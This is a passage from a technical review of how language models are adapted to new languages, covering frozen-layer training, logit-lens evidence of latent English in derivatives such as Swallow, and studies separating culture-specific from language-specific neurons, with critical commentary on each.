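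They also tried choosing layers by the number of language-specific neurons that LAPE had found in each, but this did poorly. The counts were higher in late layers, so this method gave too little weight to early ones. A method based on Fisher information, which estimates how strongly small changes to a layer's weights would affect the model's predictions, selected layers at both ends of the model and performed about as well as CogSym. This is another sign that neuron counts are a poor guide to which layers must change. The counts came from Tang and colleagues' lists for Chinese, French, Indonesian and Spanish, though, so this isn't a direct test of Javanese neurons.

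### What a frozen middle costs

CogSym's comparison with full training can't separate the effect of freezing the middle from the effect of training fewer weights. Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, come closer to separating them. They used LoRA, which leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged and adds a product of two thin matrices to it:

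W(new) = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

Training changes only A and B. A 4,096 by 4,096 attention matrix has about 16.8 million weights. With r set to 8, as in this study, A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, so together they have 65,536 weights. The method limits both how many weights are trained and how the matrix can change.

Owodunni and Kumar's method, LayRA, adds these matrices only to the first ten and last two layers, and trains the embeddings and output matrix in full. They adapted Llama 3.1 8B separately to Galician, Swahili and Urdu, using about 1.2 billion tokens for each language and no text in the languages the model already knew. They compared LayRA with LoRA in every layer, with full training, and with training all the weights of only the first and last layers, plus the embeddings and output matrix.

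The table shows accuracy on XCOPA after training on Swahili. For each XCOPA question, the model must choose which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or effect of a third, so random guessing scores 50%.

| What was trained in Llama 3.1 8B | Swahili | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 55.0 | 87.0 | 81.4 | 72.6 |
| All weights | 66.8 | 72.0 | 57.4 | 54.2 |
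| First and last layers in full | 66.0 | 83.0 | 60.2 | 53.0 |
| LoRA in all 32 layers | 66.2 | 88.0 | 70.6 | 62.0 |
| LayRA (LoRA in 12 layers) | 64.6 | 87.0 | 69.6 | 61.2 |

The version with 30 frozen layers learned almost as much Swahili as the fully trained version, at least by this measure, but its Italian fell nearly to the level of guessing. Only the embeddings, the output matrix and two layers had changed, so those changes must have caused the decline. The middle layers still had the weights that had supported good Italian, but the model could no longer use them for it. Keeping a base model's middle weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a model derived from it will keep the behaviour those weights supported.

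In five Swahili comparisons, on tests of inference and common sense with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 7B, LayRA, which keeps the middle layers frozen, achieved between 72% and 87% of the improvement from LoRA in every layer. The middle layers seem to contribute something to learning Swahili, though much less than their share of the model. The comparison is only rough, because LayRA also trains the embeddings and output matrix in full.

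The results for Llama only weakly support Owodunni and Kumar's claim that LayRA is the better way to avoid forgetting. Over eleven combinations of test and new language, LayRA's average score across old and new languages was just 0.2 points higher than that of LoRA applied to every layer. Most of the protection against forgetting seems to have come from LoRA itself. LayRA did somewhat better when the new language was Urdu, whose script Llama's tokenizer splits into many pieces.

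The choice of ten early and two late layers has little support either. Owodunni and Kumar tried several divisions for Swahili, and training the last six layers instead of the last two gave a slightly higher average on all four tests. Training only one early layer and the last ten taught the model Swahili about as well as training ten early layers and two late ones. This fits badly with Salim and colleagues' result that comprehension depends on the early layers, because all four tests measure comprehension. Trained embeddings may explain the difference, since a model with good embeddings may need little further change in its early layers. LayRA always trains the embeddings, while Salim and colleagues left them frozen when they trained from the output end.

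### From a frozen middle to a finished assistant

The Hassaniya model in *Enemray*, built on Google's Gemma 4 E4B, uses LayRA's division of layers in a full development process. The developer continued pretraining with two passes over 20.9 million tokens of Mauritanian stories, news, essays and poetry, keeping the 30 middle layers, the embeddings and the output matrix frozen.

The developer then transferred what the model had learned to Google's instruction-tuned version of the same model:

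θ(new) = θ(instruction-tuned) + 0.7 × [θ(adapted base) − θ(base)]

In the 30 frozen layers, the difference in the brackets is zero, so at this point the model had the same middle layers as Google's finished assistant, including whatever instruction tuning had changed in them. Developers train much of an assistant's behaviour during instruction tuning, which makes this model a more interesting case for inheritance than a plain base model.

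A final round of training on 46,532 conversations then adapted all 42 layers, including the middle ones. The conversations included Mauritanian culture, proverbs and everyday situations. This round used about 3.4 million tokens, far less text than the continued pretraining, but it was the part that taught the model how to answer people.

On a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations, the finished model scored 12.6 for translation from English into Hassaniya, up from 8.8 for Google's assistant. From Hassaniya into English, the score rose from 21.9 to 29.5. The model kept 95.5% of the original's accuracy in mathematics, but its success rate in programming fell from 88.4% to 74.4%. *Enemray* compares only the finished model with Google's, so the results can't show how much of the change came from the stage with a frozen middle, or whether training every layer from the start would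 have done worse. Some of the training data has restrictive licences, so the developer hasn't released the weights, and outsiders can't test the model at either stage.

### Training only a language's own neurons

*Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* goes further and freezes all of attention and nearly all of the feed-forward parts. For each of 12 languages, including Welsh, Maltese and Nepali, the researchers used LAPE to select neurons and trained only the weights into and out of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, they selected 1,150 neurons for Georgian and 6,020 for Welsh, and trained between 0.2% and 0.9% of the model. Most of these neurons were in the later layers, so the middle layers stayed mostly frozen.

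The table shows averages over the 12 languages for Llama 3.1 8B, after training on up to 100 million tokens per language. Translation scores measure overlap with reference translations, and the last column averages six English tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| What was trained | Translation into the language | Translation into English | Reading comprehension | English tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
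| Nothing (base model) | 11.6 | 28.8 | 66.5 | 63.1 |
| All weights | 9.3 | 11.4 | 21.2 | 25.5 |
| LoRA in the feed-forward parts | 15.6 | 28.0 | 56.6 | 56.1 |
| Random neurons | 15.8 | 31.0 | 59.8 | 58.8 |
| Language-specific neurons | 16.6 | 31.4 | 66.8 | 63.0 |

The fully trained models had collapsed, so this method's advantage over them, which the paper emphasises, means little. Those models' reading score is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests they often failed to give a valid answer. Llama-eus-8B, which started from the same base, lost only two points in English after full training on a larger Basque corpus mixed with English.

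The random neurons are a more useful comparison. Training them produced 4.2 of the 5.0 points gained in translation into the new languages, so a model can evidently learn much of what it needs through neurons with no special connection to the language. Choosing language-specific neurons mattered more for avoiding damage, since reading comprehension fell by almost seven points with random neurons and not at all with the selected ones. That difference may be partly due to position, because the random neurons were spread evenly over all the layers, including the middle, while the language-specific ones were mostly in late layers. Random neurons drawn from the same layers as the selected ones would be a fairer control.

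Training mostly late neurons worked, although choosing layers by neuron counts had failed for Javanese. Differences in the base models' initial language ability probably explain much of this. Llama 3.1 was already fairly good at reading the 12 languages, scoring 66.5%, and mainly needed to improve at writing them. If late layers handle production, training late neurons should help with writing, and translation did improve more into the new languages than out of them. Llama 2 started out weaker in Javanese and needed to improve at understanding it too.

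The new training changed the weights leading out of the selected neurons three to five times as much as the weights leading in, mainly in later layers. The researchers interpret this as the model reusing what its neurons already detect and changing how those neurons affect the output. This seems plausible, but larger weight changes aren't necessarily more important.

### Combining layers from two experts

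Layer swapping tests whether outer layers trained on a language can work with a middle that was never trained on it during adaptation. The table compares the merged model that Bandarkar and colleagues built from Llama 3.1 8B with its two sources, the language expert (outer layers) and the mathematics expert (middle layers). It shows average accuracy on school mathematics problems in four languages, using their default settings for the merged model:

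| Language of the problems | Base model | Language expert | Mathematics expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 32.4% |
| Telugu | 12.0% | 20.0% | 20.1% | 22.7% |
| Bengali | 29.2% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 37.1% |
| Japanese | 33.6% | 35.9% | 42.7% | 38.5% |

The merged model did better than either expert in Swahili and Telugu, so the outer layers evidently brought some language skill that the mathematics expert's middle layers could use. In Bengali and Japanese, it did worse than the mathematics expert alone. Llama was already better at problems in those languages than in Swahili and Telugu, and Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that their Japanese experts were weak, so there may have been less to gain from replacing layers.

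They also restored the first five and last two layers of the mathematics expert to Llama's original weights, and it kept its improvement. When they selected changes by size instead, they had to keep more than 70–80% of the changed weights to preserve the same gain. For mathematics at least, the position of a change predicted whether it mattered better than its size did.

This is weaker evidence than CogSym about learning with a frozen middle. Training updated all of the language expert's layers, so the outer layers learned while the middle layers were also changing. Bandarkar and colleagues expect freezing layers from the start to perform at least as well, but leave this to future work.

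### The opposite advice about late layers

Wu, Liu and colleagues (*Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, 2026) recommend training the first half of a model and freezing the second, which would freeze the late layers that CogSym trains. They continued the pretraining of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on a Chinese corpus of 262 billion tokens and tested it on C-Eval, a Chinese exam with four options per question. The model scored 29.4% when they trained only the first half, 26.6% when they trained every layer, and 25.4% when they trained only the second half. The order was the same on a second Chinese exam, CMMLU.

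These scores are all close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the C-Eval results include no score for the model before training. The top-ranked version might therefore have lost the least rather than learned the most. Qwen3 had already learned Chinese, so the experiment doesn't involve a new language, unlike adapting Llama 2 to Javanese.

The two recipes conflict less than their advice suggests. Both train early layers, but they differ on whether to train late layers, which Salim and colleagues found necessary for producing words in a new language. A multiple-choice exam hardly tests this ability, and Qwen3 could already write Chinese, so freezing its late layers would barely lower its score and might protect its existing knowledge. A developer adding a language that the base model can't write would have more reason to follow CogSym. Training only the first or second half of the layers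 doesn't keep the middle fixed, because a cut at the midpoint always leaves some middle layers open to training.

Wu and colleagues also justify their recipe with two measurements of the model's layers. One uses the logit lens to find where the probability of the model's final answer changes most:

ratio = |P(layer l) − P(layer l − 1)| ÷ P(layer l)

If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in one layer, the ratio is 0.6. The high ratios were in late layers, and the paper interprets this to mean that the model carries out the task there. But the lens tends to show a meaningful answer only late in a model, even if earlier layers did most of the computation.

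For the other measurement, they set the internal states of the worked examples in a prompt to zero after a given layer and recorded how much the output changed. The effect varied most from layer to layer early in the model, so they call the early layers sensitive and suitable for training. A simpler explanation is that attention gradually copies information from the examples to the question, so erasing the examples early removes information the model hasn't yet used, while erasing them late has little effect. The measurement may show at which layers the model uses the examples, but that doesn't determine which weights a developer can safely change.

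### Using frozen layers to test inheritance

Models with frozen middle layers could help show whether foreign values survive in those layers. Freezing keeps the layers' weights identical to the base model's, so researchers don't have to infer from a similarity score how much they changed. Researchers could adapt two copies of a base model on the same text, one with its middle layers frozen and the other with every layer trained, and then ask both copies and the base model the same moral and political questions. If both copies' answers moved equally far from the base model's, the base model's middle weights would not be what preserves its answers. If only the fully trained copy's answers moved, it would be more likely that those weights preserve them.

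The two copies would have to be about equally good at the new language, because a model that had learned less from the new text would probably stay closer to its base for that reason alone. A third copy, with the same number of layers frozen elsewhere, would help check whether freezing any large set of layers has the same effect. A shift in the answers wouldn't prove that the middle layers had never carried the values, because frozen layers can stop supporting their old behaviour when the parts around them change, as the loss of Italian in Owodunni and Kumar's experiment shows.

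None of the studies that trained models this way asked them moral or political questions. The models from *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement* would be convenient to test first, since they are public and at least 99% of the weights in the Llama versions are unchanged from Meta's originals. But 100 million tokens of web text may be too little to shift a model's moral or political answers, whichever layers are trained.

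## Does an adapted model still compute in the base model's language?

A model adapted to Japanese can write fluent Japanese while the logit lens still shows English words in its middle layers. Studies of adapted models mostly find that further training adds the new language to these layers without removing English. The implications for values depend on whether the model has learned new words for the base model's concepts or has changed the concepts, and most published tests can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

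### An English model with frozen layers

The most controlled experiment is the one in which Alabi and colleagues froze an English model's layers and found few words of the new language under the lens until the last two. They had trained the model from scratch on English Wikipedia, and they adapted it separately to German, French, Hebrew and Arabic. The adapter in each layer reduces the state x from 1,024 numbers to 64, expands the result again and adds it to the state:

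new state = x + W₂σ(W₁x)

Adapting the model with LoRA instead produced the same pattern under the lens. So did using a base model whose pretraining data included a little German, although the middle layers then showed somewhat more German.

The last two adapters also mattered most. Removing either one raised perplexity by over 100, while removing any other single adapter usually had little effect. The earlier adapters still contributed, since removing three neighbouring ones typically raised perplexity by up to 25 points in Arabic and Hebrew, and by less than 10 in German and French.

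The adapted states kept much of the English model's structure. Alabi and colleagues found the two directions along which the states of English words varied most, which separated nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. German and French words fell into similar groups along the same directions. The main directions computed from German or French had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to the English ones in most layers. Two random directions in a space of this size would typically have a similarity of about 0.03, but 0.6 still corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, so the structure was far from identical.

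They also rejected the idea that adapters write the new language into a part of the state that English doesn't use. Their reason was that setting random coordinates of the adapters' outputs to zero did substantial damage, as did zeroing the coordinates most affected by adaptation. This doesn't fully rule the idea out, because such a part could be a set of directions that each involve many coordinates, and zeroing random coordinates would damage those too.

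The main result is partly due to freezing the base model's layers. Each frozen layer had learned to process only states that came from English text, so an adapter that moved the state far from these would make the next layer's output less useful. The result also depends on the base model. In the adapted mBERT, which was multilingual before adaptation, words of the new languages were already common in the middle layers. Studying what happens when the layers themselves can change requires models like Swallow.

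### Derivatives with every layer trained

Zhong and colleagues compared Llama 2, Swallow and LLM-jp, a model trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese. All three have 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. The models had to translate a word, repeat it, or supply it from a description. The researchers tested 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese and recorded the probability of the correct word in each language at every layer.

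When the answer was Japanese, Llama 2's middle layers favoured the English word. LLM-jp's middle layers favoured the Japanese word, with almost no English in the repetition and description tasks. Swallow's middle layers showed both languages. Including Llama 2's pretraining, Swallow had been trained on roughly twenty times as much English as Japanese. Japanese still appeared in its middle layers, which suggests that recent training text has more influence than its share of the total.

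Swallow's middle layers also showed some Japanese when the task involved only French or Chinese, two languages absent from its adaptation text. Llama 2's middle layers showed almost none. The adaptation therefore seems to have affected more than the processing of Japanese, but some of the difference could come from Swallow's changed output matrix.

Derivatives in other languages give similar results. *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested four models adapted from Llama 2 or Mistral to Chinese, French or Arabic. Each had to supply missing words in its own language. The new language appeared in fairly early layers, but most of the four models still favoured English. Two of the four were adapted on text that contained no English, so at least one model still favoured English after such training. Models trained from scratch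 on English and one other language mostly favoured the other language. The exception was the French model Lucie, probably because some of the English answers were also French words.

In *OpenSeal*, Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026) tracked the change during training. They continued the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, an English model with 32 layers, on ten languages used in Southeast Asia, including Chinese. They trained one version on English sentences paired with their translations and the other on separate texts in each language. The training data for both versions also included some of OLMo 2's original English data.

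In a Chinese word-completion task, layer 24 favoured English throughout training, both in the version trained on separate texts and in the version trained on translation pairs. The later layers changed more. At layer 30, Chinese overtook English early and abruptly in the first version, but only towards the end of training in the second. This supports the outer-layer hypothesis for late layers, at least for one language and one task. The lens showed neither language clearly before layer 20, so it can't show what happened in those layers.

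The version with more English in its late layers translated better. It scored 31.1 BLEU when translating from English, against 24.2 for the other version, and 38.0 against 30.2 when translating into English. This isn't surprising, since its training consisted largely of translations, but it shows that English in the late layers isn't a sign of failed adaptation.

### How much of the English comes from the lens?

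All these results use the logit lens, which seems to overstate English. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three methods to the same internal states. The logit lens showed the most English. The tuned lens favoured the language of the task, as expected, since it is trained to reproduce the final output. The third method fits a bell-shaped distribution to each language's states at each layer, then calculates which distribution a new state most probably came from, without using the output matrix.

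This method also found less English than the ordinary lens, especially in models such as Llama 3.1, between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the layers. The lens can evidently decode a state as an English word even when the state lies in the region typical of, for example, Turkish text. The lens alone is therefore not enough to conclude that Swallow converts Japanese into English and back. Comparing Swallow with Llama 2 is safer than interpreting either result alone, because the same bias should affect both. Repeating the comparison with the third method would also remove the problem of their different output matrices.

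### When does the Japanese school year begin?

The latent language would matter more for values if it affected the content of a model's answers as well as their wording. The question about the Japanese school year suggests that it might, because Llama 2's middle layers favoured September before later layers arrived at April. Months are numbered in Japanese, so September is "nine-month" and April is "four-month". Zhong and colleagues left the number blank, and also tested Swallow and LLM-jp on the same question.

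In Swallow, "nine" appeared once, at layer 36 of 40, and in LLM-jp it didn't appear at all. Llama 2's middle layers favoured a wrong answer. If they had represented the right answer in English, the lens should have shown "April" or "four".

Zhong and colleagues show results for only this one question, though they mention a small set of such questions without saying how many it contained. They interpret September as the American answer, but the school year also begins in September in China, France and Britain. Llama 2 may simply have favoured the most common answer in its training text until later layers took account of the word "Japan".

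The 2025 study used 49 questions, which Zhong and colleagues call a relatively small sample. They first asked about the United States in English and about Japan in Japanese, and kept the model's two answers. They then asked in Japanese about "our country" instead of naming a country, and measured the probability of each answer at every layer. In Llama 2, the American answer was more probable through most of the middle layers, while in Swallow and LLM-jp the Japanese answer was more probable from earlier layers. When asked for the official language of "our country", Llama 2 gave the Japanese word for "English" as its final answer.

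But when the questions were in English, all three models favoured the American answer, so Swallow had not acquired a Japanese point of view that it applied in every language. The questions mainly test which country a model associates with "our country", and the language of the question is a reasonable clue. They provide little evidence about whether a model's knowledge or values have changed.

The two reference answers also differed in language, with the American one in English and the Japanese one in Japanese. If a middle layer favoured the English words "Mount Fuji" as the highest mountain in "our country", that would match neither. Part of Swallow's apparent shift from American to Japanese answers could therefore be a shift from English to Japanese words.

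### New labels or new concepts?

A simple model helps to separate the two kinds of change. Suppose a middle-layer state h is the sum of a part c for the concept and a part ℓ for the language:

h = c + ℓ

If adaptation changes only ℓ, the model has new labels for the same concepts, and whatever the base model associated with a concept stays in place. If it changes c, the associations themselves may be different. The school-year question shows what each possibility predicts for the middle layers of a derivative whose base model favoured September:

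| Answer favoured | In English | In Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| September | No change | New label, old association |
| April | Old label, new association | Both changed |

A study that records all four possibilities can distinguish a change of language from a change of content, which isn't possible if it follows only "September" in English and "April" in Japanese. Swallow's single "nine" at layer 36 was in Japanese, so it belongs in the top right cell, but one token in one layer is too little evidence for a conclusion.

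Zhong and colleagues provide some evidence that labels can change separately. They took 30 pairs of English and Japanese words with the same meaning and computed how Swallow's state changed on average between layer 26, where English words were usually most likely, and layer 40, the output:

shift = average over 30 words of [h₄₀ − h₂₆]

Adding this one shift to the state at layer 26 replaced the English words at the top of the list with Japanese ones. A single shift shouldn't work if each word needed its own conversion. The largest changes were in a few of the state's 5,120 numbers, and the researchers take those few to represent language. However, because the shift is an average, it leaves out whatever is particular to each word and couldn't reveal changes in individual concepts. The experiment also compares two layers of Swallow rather than Swallow with Llama 2, so it shows more about how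 Swallow produces Japanese than about what adaptation changed.

Comparing differences between states would be a more direct test. If ℓ is the same for all Japanese text, subtracting the state for "temple" from the state for "school" cancels it out, so changing only the labels would leave such differences as they were in the base model. Changing only the labels also wouldn't affect CKA on text in only one language, because CKA subtracts the average state first. If Swallow had a low CKA score with Llama 2 on Japanese text, and a derivative trained on more English didn't, that would suggest that more than the labels had changed.

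A third kind of test copies states from one prompt into another, as Dumas and colleagues did. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, added a control. They looked for sentences that Google's gemma-3-4b translated well in one direction and badly in another, for example well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into English. They then copied the state at the end of the successful prompt into the same layer of the unsuccessful one. For the control, they copied a state from a different sentence instead. If both states work equally well, the copied state carries a signal about the language but nothing about the sentence.

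At layer 16 of 34, a state from either the right sentence or the wrong one could switch the output into English, and both improved its match with the English reference by 28.5 points. From layer 17, it mattered which sentence the state came from. When both prompts already asked for the same language, the state from the right sentence improved the translation by 1.8 points and the state from the wrong one worsened it by 2.4. On a reading test, the right state raised accuracy to 71%, while the wrong one left it at 26%, about chance. The choice among languages other than English wasn't settled until about layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Llama 3.1 8B and a Qwen model.

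A signal for English can therefore be present before the content arrives, so some of the English that the lens finds in middle layers may reflect a default output language rather than English concepts. The experiment covered only pretrained models that had not been adapted to a particular language. Running it on a base model and its derivative would show whether adaptation replaces the English default, changes when the content arrives, or both. Researchers could also copy states from the base model into the derivative. If the derivative turned the base model's state for "school" into the right Japanese word, the two models would probably represent that concept similarly.

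### A model trained to reason in Japanese

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, usually in English. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that predictions inside such models develop similarly in every language, and broadly as they do in English. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) tested the effect of requiring the written reasoning to be in Japanese.

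The study compares three models. The first is Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. The second is a newer Swallow, adapted to Japanese from Qwen3 instead of Llama 2 and then trained to follow instructions and to reason in English. The third, CAT-Thinking, is this Swallow after further training that rewarded it for reasoning in Japanese. Within a few hundred steps, it was reasoning in Japanese even for questions in English. Jinnai tried the same approach on Qwen3 without the Japanese pretraining, and after 15,000 steps only 6 of 192 reasoning texts contained any Japanese. Continued pretraining evidently made Japanese reasoning much easier to elicit, although Swallow itself almost always reasoned in English when the question was in English.

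Under the logit lens, Qwen3's predictions shifted to English at an earlier layer than those of the other two models. Swallow and CAT-Thinking looked similar until the last few layers, where Swallow's predictions shifted to English and CAT-Thinking's shifted away from it. This seems to fit the outer-layer hypothesis, since the reasoning language changed while the earlier layers looked much the same.

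Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so Jinnai could only separate English from non-English tokens, which weakens the evidence. Manual inspection found many Chinese tokens in Qwen3 and Swallow, so a "non-English" layer in Swallow may have kept Chinese from its base model instead of learning Japanese. The same problem will affect any national model built on a Chinese base, because Chinese could persist as well as English.

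Jinnai also applied the lens only to the first token of the reasoning. On one science benchmark, 99.6% of CAT-Thinking's reasoning texts began with a question about whether the model was allowed to solve this type of problem, a pattern learned in training. For that benchmark at least, the lens probably showed the model computing the start of a stock phrase, which is weak evidence of the language in which it works on a problem.

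The scores on moral and cultural tests are more informative:

| Test, all in percent | Qwen3 8B | Swallow | CAT-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgments about everyday situations in Japan | 70.8 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| Moral judgments collected from English speakers, translated into Japanese | 72.9 | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| Jubaku, a test of cultural bias | 92.9 | 97.9 | 85.8 |

Swallow scored 17.5 points higher than Qwen3 on the Japanese moral judgments but only 3 points higher on the translated ones. Both tests were in Japanese, so better reading of Japanese can't easily explain the difference. Adaptation seems to have brought the model closer to Japanese moral judgments in particular. Part of the gain may have come from Swallow's later training. Some may also have come from test questions in its training text, because the Japanese test has been public since 2023.

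Making the model reason in Japanese brought no further gain, and CAT-Thinking scored below Swallow on all three tests. Jinnai suspects that CAT-Thinking's additional training, mostly on mathematics, code and logic, weakened its social judgment. The language a model reasoned in did not reliably predict how well its judgments matched those of Japanese people.

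## Are culture-specific neurons distinct from language-specific neurons?

Culture-specific neurons seem to be partly distinct from language-specific neurons. When researchers ask every question in English, some neurons still matter more for questions about one country than for questions about others, so their role can't depend only on the language. But the most direct attempt to separate the two kinds of neurons used texts that differed in subject and style as well as language. A later replication suggests that most of the neurons found in the original study were language neurons. Studies have also found culture neurons in different layers, so it is unclear whether adapting a model to a new language would change them.

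### Separating a language from its speakers' culture

Danes write most Danish text, and much of it is about Denmark. A neuron that fires on this text may respond to Danish words, to Danish subjects, or to both. To tell these apart, researchers need text in which language and culture vary separately:

| | Text in Danish | Text in English |
|---|---|---|
| About Denmark | language neuron and culture neuron fire | only culture neuron fires |
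| About Iran | only language neuron fires | neither fires |

Few studies fill all four cells. Some cover many countries in one language, and others cover one country in many languages. Comparing countries that share a language, such as Spain and Mexico, is also useful because a difference between them is unlikely to come from the language. *YaPO* (2026) introduces a benchmark of fifteen cultural contexts, including cultures that share a language but differ slightly in values and norms.

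### Subtracting language neurons from culture neurons

In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) tried to separate culture-specific neurons from language-specific ones by subtraction. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, and paired each of six languages (English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian) with one culture.

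For the cultural text, they combined 69 public datasets into MUREL, a collection of 85.2 million tokens that includes proverbs, idioms, poetry, slang, dialects, and questions about local customs. They also turned items from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, into statements such as the German for "Family is important in my life".

They first found language neurons by applying LAPE to 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. Then they applied the same entropy formula to 10 million tokens of MUREL per culture, and called the result CAPE (culture activation probability entropy). In both cases they kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. Finally, they removed each culture's language neurons from its culture neurons:

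pure Danish culture neurons = Danish culture neurons − Danish language neurons

On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained. Like the language neurons, most were in the upper layers, although Llama 2 also had a smaller peak in its earliest layers.

Switching off a culture's neurons raised perplexity mainly on held-out MUREL text from that culture. It had little effect on text from the other five cultures, and switching off random neurons had almost no effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the pure culture neurons alone produced about 76% of the increase. Namazifard and Galke conclude that models hold much of their cultural knowledge in neurons that are largely independent of language.

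This conclusion needs a test that they didn't report. They measured the damage only on MUREL, where a change of culture is usually also a change of language. If the "pure" Danish neurons are specific to culture rather than language, switching them off should do little harm to the model's handling of Danish text about chemistry or Iran.

They also found no neuron shared by all six cultures, and take this as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific. But CAPE, like LAPE, can't select a neuron that fires equally often for every group, so this result was almost inevitable.

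### What the subtraction can leave behind

Which neurons remain after subtraction depends on the cut-offs. Suppose the cut-off is 0.50 in both searches, and a neuron that responds only to the Danish language scores 0.51 on Wikipedia and 0.49 on MUREL because the texts differ. It falls below the cut-off only on MUREL, so it is counted as a pure culture neuron. A useful control would be to replace MUREL with a second sample of ordinary Danish text on subjects unrelated to Denmark. If about half of the neurons still remained after subtraction, the 56.7% would be weak evidence for culture-specific neurons.

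Some neurons classified as culture-specific may also be responding to style. Wikipedia contains little slang, dialogue or poetry, so a neuron that responds to informal Danish could remain after the subtraction. The mix of datasets also differs between cultures, so a neuron that responds to poetry might be classified as specific to Chinese culture if the Chinese portion contains more poems. Conversely, the subtraction may discard some real culture neurons, because Danish Wikipedia has many articles about Denmark and LAPE may select neurons that respond to that content.

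Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B and obtained these counts:

| Language and culture | Language neurons | Culture neurons | Left after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 914 | 412 | 60 (15%) |
| German | 1,087 | 477 | 80 (17%) |
| English | 773 | 1,059 | 644 (61%) |
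| Persian | 1,115 | 718 | 264 (37%) |
| Russian | 1,157 | 810 | 221 (27%) |
| Chinese | 2,440 | 3,897 | 2,462 (63%) |

In total, 51% of the culture neurons remained, fairly close to the original 56.7%. But Chinese accounts for over half of them, and the six percentages average only 37%.

Switching off the remaining neurons hardly affected perplexity, even on text from the matching culture. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the neurons CAPE selects are language neurons. In a second test, they switched off each set of neurons and asked the model questions in English about the corresponding culture. The scores barely changed. If the neurons carried knowledge of China, for example, switching them off should affect answers to questions about China in any language.

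The replication isn't exact, because Namazifard and Galke used the version of Gemma without instruction tuning, and settings such as text sample length may also have differed. Running both versions with the same settings would show whether instruction tuning explains the conflict.

### Asking about every country in English

Yamamoto and colleagues also developed their own method for finding neurons that help a model answer cultural questions correctly. They used BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, such as what preschool children in the UK commonly eat as a snack. The questions were multiple-choice and in English, so the language stayed the same while the culture varied. They scored each neuron by its estimated contribution to the right answer, using a calculation similar to the one Arora and colleagues used.

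Two controls removed neurons that help for reasons other than cultural knowledge. The first subtracted from each neuron's score its score on the same answer options without the question. The second discarded the neurons that mattered most in a reading exercise where the answer was a country named in the passage.

The researchers selected neurons using questions about food, work and sport, then tested the model on questions about education, family and holidays. The table compares the effect of switching off neurons that serve cultural questions in general with the average effect of switching off equal numbers of random neurons. The survey column shows how close the model's predictions come to a country's most common answer, and the other columns show accuracy in percent.

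| | Everyday life | Etiquette | Survey answers | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, unchanged | 64.2 | 58.5 | 64.1 | 79.7 |
| Culture neurons off | 37.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 | 75.1 |
| Random neurons off | 63.6 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 60.2 | 47.7 | 64.1 | 76.7 |
| Culture neurons off | 32.2 | 37.7 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| Random neurons off | 57.8 | 43.9 | 61.6 | 72.8 |

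Disabling less than 1% of Gemma's neurons removed most of its advantage over guessing (25%) on questions about everyday life, and did much less damage to its common sense. In Llama, the common-sense score fell by almost 25 points, so the selected neurons can't be specific to culture. This is a significant exception to the claim that general abilities suffer little, especially because many national models are built on Llama.

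Switching off the neurons also lowered Gemma's accuracy on short questions about each culture, asked in that culture's own language, across 13 languages. Accuracy fell from 51.1% to 42.8%, compared with 49.1% when random neurons were switched off.

A second search looked for neurons tied to a single country. On average over six models, switching off the Mexican neurons harmed answers about Mexico most and answers about Spain second most. All the questions were in English, so the Spanish language can't directly explain this link. But these neurons don't act as a general signal for a country. The strongest Iranian neuron in Gemma contributed positively to the answers to only 38% of the questions about Iran that the model answered with confidence, so it probably supports particular pieces of knowledge.

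### Crossing languages with countries

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Language over Content*, varied both language and country. They asked Gemma 2 2B the same 50 questions about seven countries in seven language varieties, counting British and American English separately, and likewise the Korean of North and South Korea and the Spanish of Spain and Mexico. For each set they mapped the internal features that contributed to the answer and the strength of the links between them. They then measured how far two such maps overlap:

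overlap = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) ÷ Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the strengths of link i in the two maps. The result is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no links in common.

The overlap was never above 0.03 for questions about the same country in two languages, but ranged from 0.04 to 0.60 for questions about two countries in the same language. Cho and colleagues conclude that models store cultural knowledge mainly in language-dependent paths, which seems to conflict with the evidence for concepts shared across languages.

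However, the measure may mostly reflect the wording of the questions. In American English, the overlap was between 0.43 and 0.54 for any two of Spain, Mexico and China, whose names are one word, and between 0.30 and 0.56 for any two of South Korea, North Korea, "the US" and "the UK", whose names are two words. For pairs with one country from each group, it never exceeded 0.19. Spain therefore overlapped far more with China than with the UK, which is hard to explain by culture but would make sense if the extra word in "the UK" shifts the position of every word after it. A better test of whether cultural knowledge is shared would compare only the middle layers and use country names of equal length.

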